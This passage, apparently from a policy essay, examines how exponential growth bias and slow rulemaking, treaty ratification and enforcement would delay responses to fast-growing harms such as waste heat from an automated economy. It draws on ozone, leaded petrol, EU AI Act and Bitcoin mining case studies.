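| New emissions of a known, regulated gas | Much of the CFC-11 traced to eastern China | About 6½ years | 90 times |
| Slow global trend with large natural variation | Growth in the energy imbalance established | At least 14 years of data, with the causes still in dispute | Beyond every threshold |
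| Substance that nobody measures | PFOS found in wildlife worldwide | About 50 years | Beyond every threshold |

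## Allowing for how badly people judge exponential growth

By the time scientists agree on what is changing and why, the quantity they have measured may be only 1% or 2% of its catastrophic level. The response will then depend on how politicians and voters expect that quantity to grow. If they expect it to rise by about the same amount every year, they will think the problem is generations away, and an accurate measurement will not alarm them. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that many people do expect this. They call the tendency to underestimate how fast a quantity grows when it increases by a constant percentage "exponential growth bias".

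*The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report on whether population and industry could keep growing on a finite planet, illustrated the problem with a riddle. A water lily doubles in size every day and would cover its pond in 30 days, choking everything else in the water. The owner decides to leave it alone until it covers half the pond. That happens on day 29, which leaves one day to save the pond. As with Bartlett's bacteria, half the growth comes in the last doubling. On day 20 the lily covers only about a thousandth of the pond.

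The Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people check the first answer that comes to mind, includes a version of the riddle with 48 days. Teichman and Zamir (2022) point out in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* that the intuitive answer is 24 days and the correct one is 47.

### What an observer sees at each doubling

The lily example also works with waste heat. Suppose waste heat doubles every year and the catastrophic level is 8 watts per square metre, which would cause 6 K of warming at the IPCC's rate. The table starts at one per cent of that level, 0.08 watts per square metre, which is about twice today's figure. The warming column allows for the time the sea takes to heat up. The next column shows how much time an observer would think was left if they assumed that waste heat would rise by last year's amount every year.

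| Year | Share of catastrophic level | Warming so far | Years left on a straight line | Years actually left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01 K | 198 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.02 K | 98 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.04 K | 48 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 8% | 0.08 K | 23 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 16% | 0.16 K | 10.5 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 32% | 0.33 K | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 64% | 0.65 K | 1.1 | 0.6 |

For the first three years, the warming is smaller than the usual year-to-year variation of around 0.1 K. Energy statistics show industry doubling, but most people would probably see that as an economic boom. Between years 2 and 3, the mismatch between satellite and ocean measurements becomes too large to dismiss. In year 3, an official who extends a straight line through the last two readings expects the danger in 23 years, but it is less than four years away. This method gives a roughly correct estimate only in the final year.

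Suppose a government will act once it believes that catastrophe is less than ten years away. If it understands doubling, it acts on the first reading, but if it assumes linear growth, it waits until just after year 4, and four of the 6.6 years are gone before anyone drafts a law. The formula for the response window omits this delay because it assumes that people understand a finding as soon as they have it.

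### How far off people are

Real people do better than a straight-line forecast, but many do only slightly better. In 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed participants an air pollution index that read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 for the years 1970 to 1974. Some estimated the value for 1979, and others estimated the year in which the index would reach 25,000 if nobody intervened. The index was growing about 2.7-fold a year, so the 1979 value would have been over 20,000. In some versions of the experiment, 90% of the answers were less than half the correct figure and two-thirds were less than a tenth of it. Showing the numbers as a curve didn't help, and neither did asking for a forecast for each year in turn.

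Teichman and Zamir report recent criticism of this experiment. Its numbers don't follow an exponential curve exactly, and pollution need not grow exponentially, so a participant who expected the growth to slow down wasn't necessarily making a mistake. Teichman and Zamir still consider the bias well established, because many later experiments with different designs found it too.

One later experiment suggests that more frequent environmental monitoring could make people's forecasts of exponential growth worse. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, asked 128 psychology students to continue several series of numbers. Each series covered the same range for all students, but some saw three points, such as 3, 20 and 148, while others saw five or seven. Students who saw more points made worse forecasts. For the series from 3 to 148,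 the correct answer was about 8,100, but the curves fitted to the students' answers imply typical forecasts of about 780 from three points, 440 from five and 320 from seven.

Wagenaar and Timmers think people judge growth by the steps between consecutive readings, which get smaller as readings become more frequent. If so, daily satellite readings would make an economy's growth look harmless, since an economy that doubles every year grows by only 0.2% a day. The students also multiplied the last number by roughly the same factor whether a series was growing fast or extremely fast. If the public reasons the same way, people might not worry much more on hearing that the doubling time had fallen from three years to one.

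### Household finance and overconfidence

People make the same mistake with their own money, where they have good reason to get it right. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) used American surveys from the 1970s and 1980s in which households estimated the total they would pay for a $1,000 purchase repaid in 12 monthly instalments, and then the interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 might say 20%, but the true rate is about 35% a year, because the borrower owes less every month.

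Households that underestimated the rate more also borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman allowed for many other differences. This suggests that the bias isn't limited to laboratory puzzles, though the comparison can't prove that it caused the borrowing.

The size of the mistake varies from person to person. When the psychologists Fabian Christandl and Detlef Fetchenhauer asked participants how they had reached their answers, about a third had multiplied the growth rate by the number of years and ignored compounding entirely. Levy and Tasoff (2015), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, found a similar share in a survey of Americans. They describe people's errors with a model in which a person treats a fraction θ of a sum as growing with compound interest and the rest as growing with simple interest. Applied to a quantity that grows at a rate i for t years,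 the person expects growth by a factor of

θ × (1 + i)^t + (1 − θ) × (1 + i × t)

If an economy doubles every year, i is 1. Someone with θ = 1 correctly expects it to be 128 times its original size after seven years, while someone with θ = 0.5 expects 68 times and someone with θ = 0 expects eight times.

People could make up for the bias by asking for help, but often they don't know they need it. *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants were too confident both in their answers and in their ability to work them out with a spreadsheet. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (2019), Cordes, Foltice and Langer offered participants help with the arithmetic at a price. The amount people would pay had little relation to how much the help would have improved their answers. An official with the same overconfidence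 would see no reason to commission a proper forecast.

### The pandemic as a test

During COVID-19, this bias affected opinions on public policy. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, ran three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020, when cases were doubling about every three days. In the first study, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses rose in almost a straight line and underestimated the growth by 45.7%. The guesses were too low for the last two days but too high for the first three, so participants weren't ignoring the virus. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did.

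The other two studies tested ways to correct the mistake. In one, half the participants read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates improved, though only partly, and they supported social distancing more than the others did. In the last study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days ahead, after five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. Participants who forecast in five three-day steps gave estimates 173% higher than those who made a single forecast, and they were more willing to support distancing and a lockdown.

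The evidence on opinions is weaker than the evidence on estimates. If the instructions had done nothing, differences in support as large as these would have appeared by chance about one time in 50. Lammers and colleagues also suggest that one reason their corrections worked, when earlier ones had mostly failed, is that participants were reading about the virus every day. An automated economy that was making people richer probably wouldn't frighten them in the same way.

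New York City had about 203,000 confirmed COVID-19 cases by the end of May 2020. In a simulation that Teichman and Zamir cite, the total would have been about 41,000 if distancing had begun a week earlier and about 1.4 million if it had begun a week later. They argue that laws will tend to come late whenever a harm grows exponentially, either because politicians underestimate exponential growth or because they answer to voters who do. They accept that nobody can yet prove this, because the experiments tested individuals rather than governments, and governments had other reasons to hesitate over closing schools and businesses.

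### What reduces the bias

Several obvious remedies do little. Teichman and Zamir's review describes one experiment in which raising the prize for accuracy from $15 to $75 had no effect, and another in which people with calculators or pencil and paper did no better than people without. Forecasting software may help somewhat. Practice works well if feedback is immediate. In one experiment, participants predicted the next number in a series 100 times, saw the correct answer after each prediction and became very accurate. People forecasting global warming get that kind of feedback only about once a year.

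Changing how the growth is described takes almost no effort and works better. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, found a much smaller bias when they gave people a doubling time instead of a percentage growth rate. The last study by Lammers and colleagues suggests that knowing the doubling time is not enough and that people still have to work through the doublings, because the group that guessed in one go also knew the doubling time.

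People also misjudge measures that slow growth. According to *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, they underestimate how many infections such measures prevent, and by more than their bias about growth would predict. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of participants gave a number smaller than the difference between their own forecasts with and without the measure. When asked how much time the measure would gain, the typical participant answered correctly. In the central case, a law that doubled the doubling time just as waste heat reached 1% of its catastrophic level would gain 6.6 years, and voters would probably understand that better than a figure in watts.

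On a logarithmic chart, each step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so exponential growth appears as a straight line that people can extend with a ruler. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants made forecasts from 20 charts during the pandemic. They underestimated growth most on ordinary charts that showed a later stage of an epidemic, while their forecasts from logarithmic charts were close to the target. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and also found less bias with logarithmic scales, among people who knew more mathematics, and when the data were free of noise. But a logarithmic chart can mislead readers about the present, because a rise from 1% to 10% looks the same as a rise from 10% to 100%.

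People also judge exponential growth better when they are shown a quantity that shrinks. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, about a quarter of participants gave correct forecasts when the numbers fell instead of rising. Agencies that monitor the planet could publish the number of doublings left before a threshold, which falls by one a year in the central case. This would help only if people accepted the threshold. Several estimates in the table of thresholds differ by two or three doublings.

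### How well experts predict fast growth

Governments would ask specialists, who do somewhat better than the public. Advanced students of economics and business still misjudged exponential growth in Christandl and Fetchenhauer's experiments, though less than other students did. Specialists also have models to calculate the compounding. Teichman and Zamir therefore want governments to give expert bodies more say over threats that grow exponentially.

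Models can be wrong too, because the modeller has to assume when growth will slow. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar panels, the International Energy Agency expected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016. The agency's staff understood compound growth, but they assumed that the rate would soon fall.

The Forecasting Research Institute has compared the predictions of experts on AI with those of superforecasters, people who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made predictions in 2022, and 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated how well AI would score on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters by more, according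 to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

Experts also underestimated AI progress in a newer survey. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026, reports that the median expert predicted the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. One reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them, so the jump was smaller than it looked. Members of the public would probably have done worse, since they expect less AI progress than experts in about 70% of comparable forecasts, according to a summary of the institute's surveys.

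These results are only indirect evidence about exponential growth. A test score can't go above 100%, so a forecaster can be badly wrong about one without misjudging compound growth. Revenue has no such ceiling. A writer on the blog Planned Obsolescence, who follows AI closely, recorded her predictions for 2025 in advance. Her forecasts of test scores were slightly too high, but her forecast of AI companies' revenue was much too low. She is only one forecaster, but her larger error was about revenue, which is more like industrial growth than test scores are.

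The Institute's panel has also forecast the capacity of the world's largest data centres, which was 36 gigawatts in 2024. The median expert expects 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, the median superforecaster 86 and the public 83. All three forecasts imply that capacity will double every four to five years, and nobody can score them yet. In June 2026, the panel answered a question from its first survey again, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If the panel keeps answering repeated questions, the Institute can check whether experts revise their forecasts quickly enough when growth surprises them.

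### When growth stops by itself

Experts can also expect too much growth. American utilities in the early 1970s planned for electricity use to keep rising at about 7% a year, the rate in Bartlett's talk. At that rate it would have grown nearly 30-fold in 50 years, but it little more than doubled. Utilities cancelled more than 100 of the nuclear reactors they had ordered, and in 1983 a public power agency in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

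Most fast growth eventually slows because it runs out of customers, materials or space. Expecting it to slow is therefore often sensible, and this habit may explain part of what looks like bias in the experiments. Teichman and Zamir warn that it would be overly cautious to treat everything that grows rapidly as a threat that needs a fierce response. With that policy, governments would have halted many useful new technologies while they were still small.

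Early readings can't show which curves will flatten. Growth that levels off at a ceiling K often follows a logistic curve, on which the growth rate is r × (1 − y/K), where y is the present level and r is the rate at the start. Two pollutants could both be at 1% of their catastrophic levels and doubling about once a year, even though one will keep doubling and the other will level off at a fifth of its catastrophic level and do no great harm.

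| Years later | Pollutant that keeps doubling | Pollutant that levels off at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 4% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 8% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 16% | 9.1% |

With noisy instruments, scientists might need three years to tell the harmless pollutant from the dangerous one. Waiting that long would avoid a false alarm over the harmless one but use up nearly half of the 6.6 years available to stop the dangerous one. Whether to wait depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If halting harmless growth would do a hundredth as much harm as the catastrophe, acting at once is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe is above about 1%.

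Knowing what limits growth can be a faster way to tell whether it will become dangerous than watching the curve. Uranium for today's kind of reactor would run out long before waste heat became dangerous, so a government that banned reactors because their heat was doubling every year would be acting on a false alarm. Coal would not run out soon enough to flatten the carbon curve in time, so anyone who expects it to flatten needs to name another cause.

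## Timing legislation, treaties and enforcement

Once scientists have confirmed a finding, a government normally goes through six stages before it halts the growth. Campaigners and officials first put the problem on the agenda by persuading people in power to deal with it ahead of other business. Officials draft a measure, and then an agency, a parliament or a group of countries adopts it. Companies that object may challenge it in court. Most measures give companies a phase-in period to comply. Finally, inspectors check whether companies have complied and enforce the rules if they haven't.

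Speeding up one stage of regulation helps only a little if the others take as long as before. AI tools could draft a regulation in an afternoon, but public comment would still take months and courts would still hear any appeal on their usual schedule, unless those procedures changed too.

### Rules and laws

American federal agencies make rules under laws that Congress has passed. An agency usually publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, answers them and publishes a final version. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, timed 16 rules on health, safety, the environment and finance for *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). They took just over four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The four rules from the Environmental Protection Agency averaged five and a half years, and the four from the financial regulator averaged just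 over one.

GAO studied only 16 rules and warns that they don't represent all rules. The sample may also understate how long rulemaking takes, because agency staff sometimes worked on an issue for years before the official start. For most of the rules studied, preparing the proposal took at least as long as everything that followed. Officials told GAO that rules move faster when Congress or a court sets a deadline.

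The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen studied a larger set of rules, those with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year. These took about two and a half years on average and almost four at the EPA, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* reports that rules with an extra early round of public comment took 4.4 years, about twice as long as rules without one. Legal Planet notes that the extra round may not cause the delay, since agencies may use it mainly for difficult rules. The workplace safety agency was the slowest, averaging 12 years for its major rules and taking more than 19 for its rule on silica dust, according to *Public Citizen*, a report on the study in the magazine Safety+Health.

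American agencies that regulate pollution are among the slower rule-makers, though rule-making may not be slow in general. The libertarian Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* puts the median rule-making time at 13 months and argues that long delays are confined to certain agencies. Cato gives two and a half years for a significant rule from the EPA's air office, the lowest of the three estimates for the EPA.

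European Union laws appear to take less time than the EPA's rules. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) found that laws agreed at first reading in the 2019–2024 term took 17 months on average, and those agreed at second reading took 39. About 86% passed at first reading, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025). The count starts when the European Commission publishes its proposal, so it excludes the years of agenda-setting and drafting beforehand. It also excludes the phase-in, which often lasts about two years.

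Environmental reviews delay the project instead of the regulation. A large American project that needs federal approval may require an environmental impact statement, and building can't start until officials finish it. The median time to complete one fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). An economy couldn't double every year if each new factory needed a two-year review.

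In practice, federal environmental review does little to slow industrial growth. About 99% of reviews take a shorter route than a full impact statement, such as the environmental assessment, which averaged under ten months for transport projects. Politicians also tend to see the delay as a fault. Congress set a two-year limit on impact statements in 2023, and since 2025 developers have been able to pay a fee for a one-year review.

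Court cases can add years to either process. Opponents challenged in court 28% of the large American transport and energy projects that completed an impact statement between 2010 and 2018, and nearly two-thirds of the solar projects, so lawsuits also delay cleaner alternatives to coal. Lawsuits can also prevent a rule from ever being enforced. The EPA finished its Clean Power Plan, which limited carbon dioxide from power stations, in August 2015. The Supreme Court suspended it six months later, before any power station had to comply, and ruled in June 2022 that the agency had exceeded its powers.

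### Treaties

A treaty adds another wait because it binds a country only after that country has ratified it, usually through a vote in its parliament, and enough countries have done so for it to enter into force. In Mazzega's (2024) study of environmental treaties adopted between 1958 and 2018, the median treaty took 4.4 years to enter into force and the slowest took 17. Countries that ratified a treaty took a median of 5.1 years to do so, but most countries have ratified fewer than half of the treaties in the study. Negotiating a treaty also takes time. Governments talked for nearly two decades about protecting marine life on the high seas before they adopted a treaty in June 2023 (Mishra 2025, *UN 'high seas' treaty clears ratification threshold*). When it took effect in January 2026, governments were still preparing the first meeting of its members (IISD, *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*).

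Some treaties take effect much faster. The UN climate convention of 1992 took 1.86 years to enter into force and the biodiversity convention took 1.57, according to Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*. The Paris climate agreement took less than 11 months, from December 2015 to November 2016.

Countries accepted the Paris agreement quickly partly because it asked for little. They set their own emissions targets and have no legal duty to meet them, as Fredriksson, Sharma and Wollscheid (2024) explain in *Legal Traditions and the Ratification of the Paris Agreement*. The paper cites research that credits the agreement with lower emissions and less expected warming. Still, the agreement has not yet halted the growth in carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, which are higher now than in 2015. Other studies cited in the paper found that countries are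 less likely to ratify a treaty with stricter obligations, though one found that stricter monitoring and enforcement had no such effect. A treaty that capped industrial growth would have very strict obligations, so the Paris timetable is a poor guide to how quickly countries would accept it.

### The ozone layer

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland first warned in June 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned the gases in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries followed. CFC use fell for several years but then rose again, because companies were using more in refrigeration, foam and electronics cleaning. Treaty talks began in 1982. The first result, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, committed governments to cooperate on research but set no limits on production.

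British scientists reported the ozone hole two months later. Negotiators agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while aircraft over Antarctica were still collecting the evidence that chlorine was the cause. The Protocol entered into force in January 1989. From that July, industrialised countries had to hold their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then halve it within about ten years. Later meetings required those countries to end their use by January 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and didn't have to freeze their use until 1999.

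People often call the Montreal Protocol the most successful environmental treaty, and it was fast compared with other treaties. The freeze in industrialised countries began less than two years after scientists confirmed the cause of the ozone loss. It helped that a few chemical companies made most CFCs, and that the largest, DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, expected to sell the substitutes. CFCs were also a small part of the economy, the public feared skin cancer, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. Members could tighten the Protocol's limits without negotiating a new treaty each time, which also helped.

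The two-year timeline also depended on 13 years of earlier work. By 1987 governments had been negotiating for five years, and chemists had been studying the reactions for even longer. The response to a harm that nobody had predicted would have to start without that work. An industry that doubled every year would have grown more than 30,000-fold in the 15 years between the first warning and the freeze.

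Chlorine from CFCs stays in the air for decades, and scientists don't expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until about 2066. Illegal production of CFC-11 in eastern China showed that enforcement was still needed.

### Leaded petrol

Engineers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. In October 1922, before the compound went on sale, a scientist at the US Public Health Service warned that it would be a serious danger to public health. Two years later, an accident at a refinery in New Jersey poisoned dozens of workers and killed five. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 while a government committee investigated. The committee had only months to work, and in January 1926 it reported finding no good grounds for a ban. It recommended further research, but the government left nearly all of that research to the industry for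 the next four decades.

The industry's scientists argued that lead was a natural part of the human body and that critics had to prove harm before anyone restricted it. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that modern Americans carried far more lead than was natural. Congress gave the EPA the power to regulate fuel additives in 1970, and the agency issued limits on lead in gasoline in December 1973. Manufacturers sued, and a court overturned the limits in January 1975. A larger panel of the same court restored them in March 1976 by five votes to four. After further delays, the limits took full effect in about 1980.

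The later cuts were much quicker. In March 1985 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in each gallon of leaded petrol by about 90%, with a deadline of January 1986. By then the agency had clear legal authority and strong medical evidence, and most new cars already used unleaded petrol. Americans' average blood lead level fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. The United States banned leaded petrol for ordinary cars in 1996.

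More than 100 countries were still selling leaded petrol in 2002, when the UN Environment Programme began a campaign against it. The British company Innospec, which made the lead additive, admitted in 2010 that it had bribed officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying the additive. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost 99 years after the first warning. A decision to end sales in one country did not prevent them in others, even though the evidence was public and substitutes were on the market.

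### The EU AI Act

The European Commission published an AI strategy in April 2018. In July 2019 its incoming president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to propose legislation within her first 100 days in office. The proposal came in April 2021, more than 16 months after she took office. Most of its requirements applied to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or control critical infrastructure.

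ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the European Parliament was still debating the EU's AI Act. The Commission's proposal barely covered general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on any subject, so legislators had to add new rules for them. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, over three years after the proposal. That was about twice the average time for a law passed at first reading.

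The EU AI Act's bans on a few uses of AI applied from February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due in August 2026, with another year for AI built into regulated products. But the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and about eight months later legislators approved an amendment that moved the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

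An industry that doubled every year from the date of the proposal would be almost 100 times larger by the first of the new dates and about 155 times larger by the second. The Act doesn't try to halt growth, and a halt would probably meet more opposition than the Act's duties. But the EU was regulating mostly future risks, and its members might move faster in an emergency.

The next table shows how many years each stage took. For leaded petrol, it covers only the United States and ends with the 1996 ban.

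| Stage | Ozone protection | Leaded petrol in the US | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 7½ | 48 | 1 |
| Drafting and adoption | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Legal challenge | None of importance | 2½ | None of importance so far |
| Phase-in | 7 in industrialised countries, 21 elsewhere | 19½ | 3 to 4 |

The table has no row for enforcement because enforcement has no clear end. Volkswagen sold diesel cars from 2008 with software that cut their emissions only during official tests. The law was already strict enough, but American regulators didn't expose the software until 2015.

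### The fastest responses

Governments can also stop an activity within days or even hours. On 11 September 2001, American air traffic officials ordered about 4,500 aircraft to land and cleared the skies of commercial flights in about two and a half hours. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, China grounded the model the next day and the United States did so on 13 March. But another 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia more than four months earlier, and the model had kept flying because regulators didn't yet accept that its design was the cause.

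Governments have also shut down heavy industry quickly. Four days after the earthquake that caused the Fukushima nuclear disaster in March 2011, the German government announced that the country's seven oldest reactors would shut down for three months. None of them produced power again. German courts later ruled that one of the orders was unlawful, partly because the authorities hadn't given the operator a hearing, but by then the reactors had been off for years.

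The pandemic produced the largest halt. Italy locked down the whole country less than three weeks after it discovered its first local outbreak. By early April 2020, daily carbon dioxide emissions worldwide were about 17% below their 2019 average, a larger and faster cut than any climate policy has achieved. But by December, emissions were higher than a year earlier.

American agencies can issue rules faster when they have "good cause", including in emergencies. If waiting would be impracticable, for example, they can skip public comment and the 60 days that normally pass before a major rule takes effect. GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that agencies claimed good cause to skip the waiting period for 70 of the 462 major rules issued between January 2021 and January 2025. They described 31 of the 70 as responses to an emergency, and 28 of those concerned COVID-19. In a separate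 report in August 2026, GAO found that agencies' use of good cause to skip public comment peaked in 2020 and 2021 and then returned to more typical levels.

Emergency rules are easier to overturn because officials have had less time to justify them. In November 2021 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, whose ordinary rules take a decade or more, issued an emergency rule requiring large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested. The Supreme Court blocked it ten weeks later.

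Most of the fast responses had three things in common. People could see the harm or easily imagine it happening to them. Officials already had the legal power to act. And they usually had to command only a few organisations, such as airlines or power companies. China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining had only the last two. Lockdowns had to reach everyone, but most people obeyed because they were frightened.

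An automated economy might have none of these advantages by the time its heat or pollution became dangerous. The damage would appear some time after its cause, while goods were getting cheaper. Emergency powers usually cover a specific danger, such as an unsafe aircraft, and may not apply to thousands of factories that each obey the law. The number of organisations that officials had to stop would depend on when they acted. Early on, they could halt growth by ordering a few makers of robots, chips or power equipment to stop production, but later the factories might make all of these themselves. People also put up with the emergency orders because they were temporary and normal life was expected to resume, whereas an order to stop industrial growth would have no obvious end.

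### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Legal scholars call the gap between fast technology and slow law the "pacing problem". In *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), the American writer Larry Downes argued that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change only in small steps. If a government spends six years on a measure, the economy grows fourfold in that time in the slow case and 64-fold in the central case.

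The pacing problem is less serious if existing laws already cover the new technology. A law that limits the heat a factory puts into a river applies to a robot factory as well as to an old paper mill, and nobody has to rewrite it. But most pollution laws set limits per site or per unit of output, not on the total, so a thousand factories that each pollute little could all have permits and together still overheat the river.

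The British philosopher David Collingridge described a deeper difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change or stop a new technology, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have built factories around it, workers and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol fits this pattern closely. A ban in 1925 would have affected a product sold for only two years, but by 1973 refineries and engines all over the world had been designed to use it.

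An exponentially growing sector is easy to shut down only for a short time. Suppose an automated sector uses 2% of the world's energy when it first shows up in statistics, its use doubles every year, and everyone else's use stays constant. Shutting it down at that point would reduce world energy use by 2%. Four years later it would use about a quarter of the world's energy, and seven years later more than 70%. By then people would depend on it for most of what they bought, as the public comes to do in Critch's stories.

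Legislators can act early, without knowing the details, by giving an agency standing powers to measure an industry and to restrict it if a danger appears. The agency can then move directly from a finding to an order, which removes most of the agenda-setting and adoption stages. The EPA's 1985 lead cut took ten months because Congress had granted the necessary power 15 years before. The AI Act applies the same idea on a smaller scale by letting the Commission add new uses to the high-risk list without proposing a new law.

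Collingridge similarly advised people to choose technologies they could still change later and to avoid depending too heavily on any one of them. That would mean keeping ordinary factories and farms in working order while the automated ones grew, with some loss of efficiency.

Standing powers have their own weaknesses. An agency has to choose to use them against companies that will be rich and popular, and its leaders may answer to a government that wants growth. The courts can narrow the powers, as the Supreme Court did when it ruled on the Clean Power Plan. An agency's orders also apply only within its own country, and a country that used its powers would lose industry to countries that didn't, unless they had agreed on the limits beforehand. Officials who set limits early, based on a guess about the danger, may restrict something harmless. That mistake is easier to correct if the law sets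 a date for review.

### Response times against the response window

The table compares the response times with the earlier example of 6.6 doublings, which take 20 years in the slow case, 6.6 years in the central case and 6.6 months in the fast case. A figure above 100%, or a multiple, means the response comes too late. The figures for the American and European rules each include an assumed two-year phase-in.

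| Speed | Response | Time | Slow case: share of window used | Central case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Emergency order under existing powers | Up to 4 weeks | Under 1% | 1% | 14% |
| Fast | Ozone protection, from confirmed cause to freeze in industrialised countries | 1.8 years | 9% | 26% | 3 times |
| Typical | EU law passed at first reading | 3.4 years | 17% | 51% | 6 times |
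| Typical | Environmental treaty, from adoption to entry into force only | 4.4 years | 22% | 67% | 8 times |
| Typical | Major rule from the EPA | 6 years | 30% | 90% | 11 times |
| Typical | EU AI Act, from proposal to first high-risk duties | 6.6 years | 33% | 100% | 12 times |
| Slow | Ozone protection, from first warning to phase-out in industrialised countries | 21.5 years | 108% | 3 times | 39 times |
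| Slow | Leaded petrol, from first warning to last national ban | 99 years | 5 times | 15 times | 179 times |

These figures do not include the time needed for detection. If scientists first notice the growth as a mismatch in the planet's energy balance and take two years to find the cause, the central case leaves two years for the response. That is enough for an emergency order, or for a freeze as quick as the one on CFCs if governments had already done the groundwork. An ordinary EU law or EPA rule would come too late. In the slow case, ten years would remain after the same investigation, which is enough for any of the typical responses but not for the slow ones.

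In the central case, governments that acted on energy statistics would have about 12 years left to respond, twice as long as the EPA takes to make a major rule. They would still have to persuade other countries to follow, and the median environmental treaty takes more than a third of that time to enter into force after adoption. In the fast case, officials who waited for annual statistics would have little more than a month left, and the only response on record that quick is an emergency order.

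## Checking the estimates against Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is probably the closest thing today to an industry that runs itself. Warehouses of computers turn electricity into money with a few technicians on site. For about three years, their electricity use doubled faster than the economy does in the central case. Several governments tried to measure, tax or stop the industry, and the dates show how long they took.

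### Why mining uses electricity

Bitcoin is a digital currency that no bank or government runs. Its users share a record of every payment, and about every ten minutes someone adds a new batch of payments, called a block. To add a block, a computer must find a number that, combined with the block's data in a standard formula, gives a result starting with enough zeros. Nobody knows a shortcut, so the computers guess trillions of times a second. Their owners are called miners, and the first to find a number that works earns new bitcoins plus fees from the people making payments.

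Extra machines don't produce extra bitcoins. About every two weeks, the software adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle so that blocks keep arriving every ten minutes no matter how many computers compete. A miner who buys more machines gets a larger share of a fixed reward until rivals buy more too. For the same reason, better machines haven't cut electricity use. The best ones now need about a seventeenth as much electricity per guess as in 2014, according to *Cryptocurrency's Energy Paradox*, a briefing from the American energy research institute EPRI, but miners have responded by guessing far more often.

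The value of the reward limits how much electricity miners can afford. They now earn 3.125 bitcoins a block, or about 450 a day. At the March 2026 price of about $71,000, that is worth $32 million a day. If electricity costs five cents a kilowatt-hour, the whole reward would buy enough to run 27 gigawatts of machines continuously. Transaction fees raise this limit a little. If the price of a bitcoin doubles, the limit doubles, and old machines that were losing money become worth switching on again. But the reward halves about every four years, most recently in April 2024, which halves the limit unless the price rises.

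### The growth record

People outside the industry usually rely on the Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index, which University of Cambridge researchers launched in July 2019. At the time, it estimated that mining used 53 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, as CoinGeek reported, roughly as much as Portugal. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.

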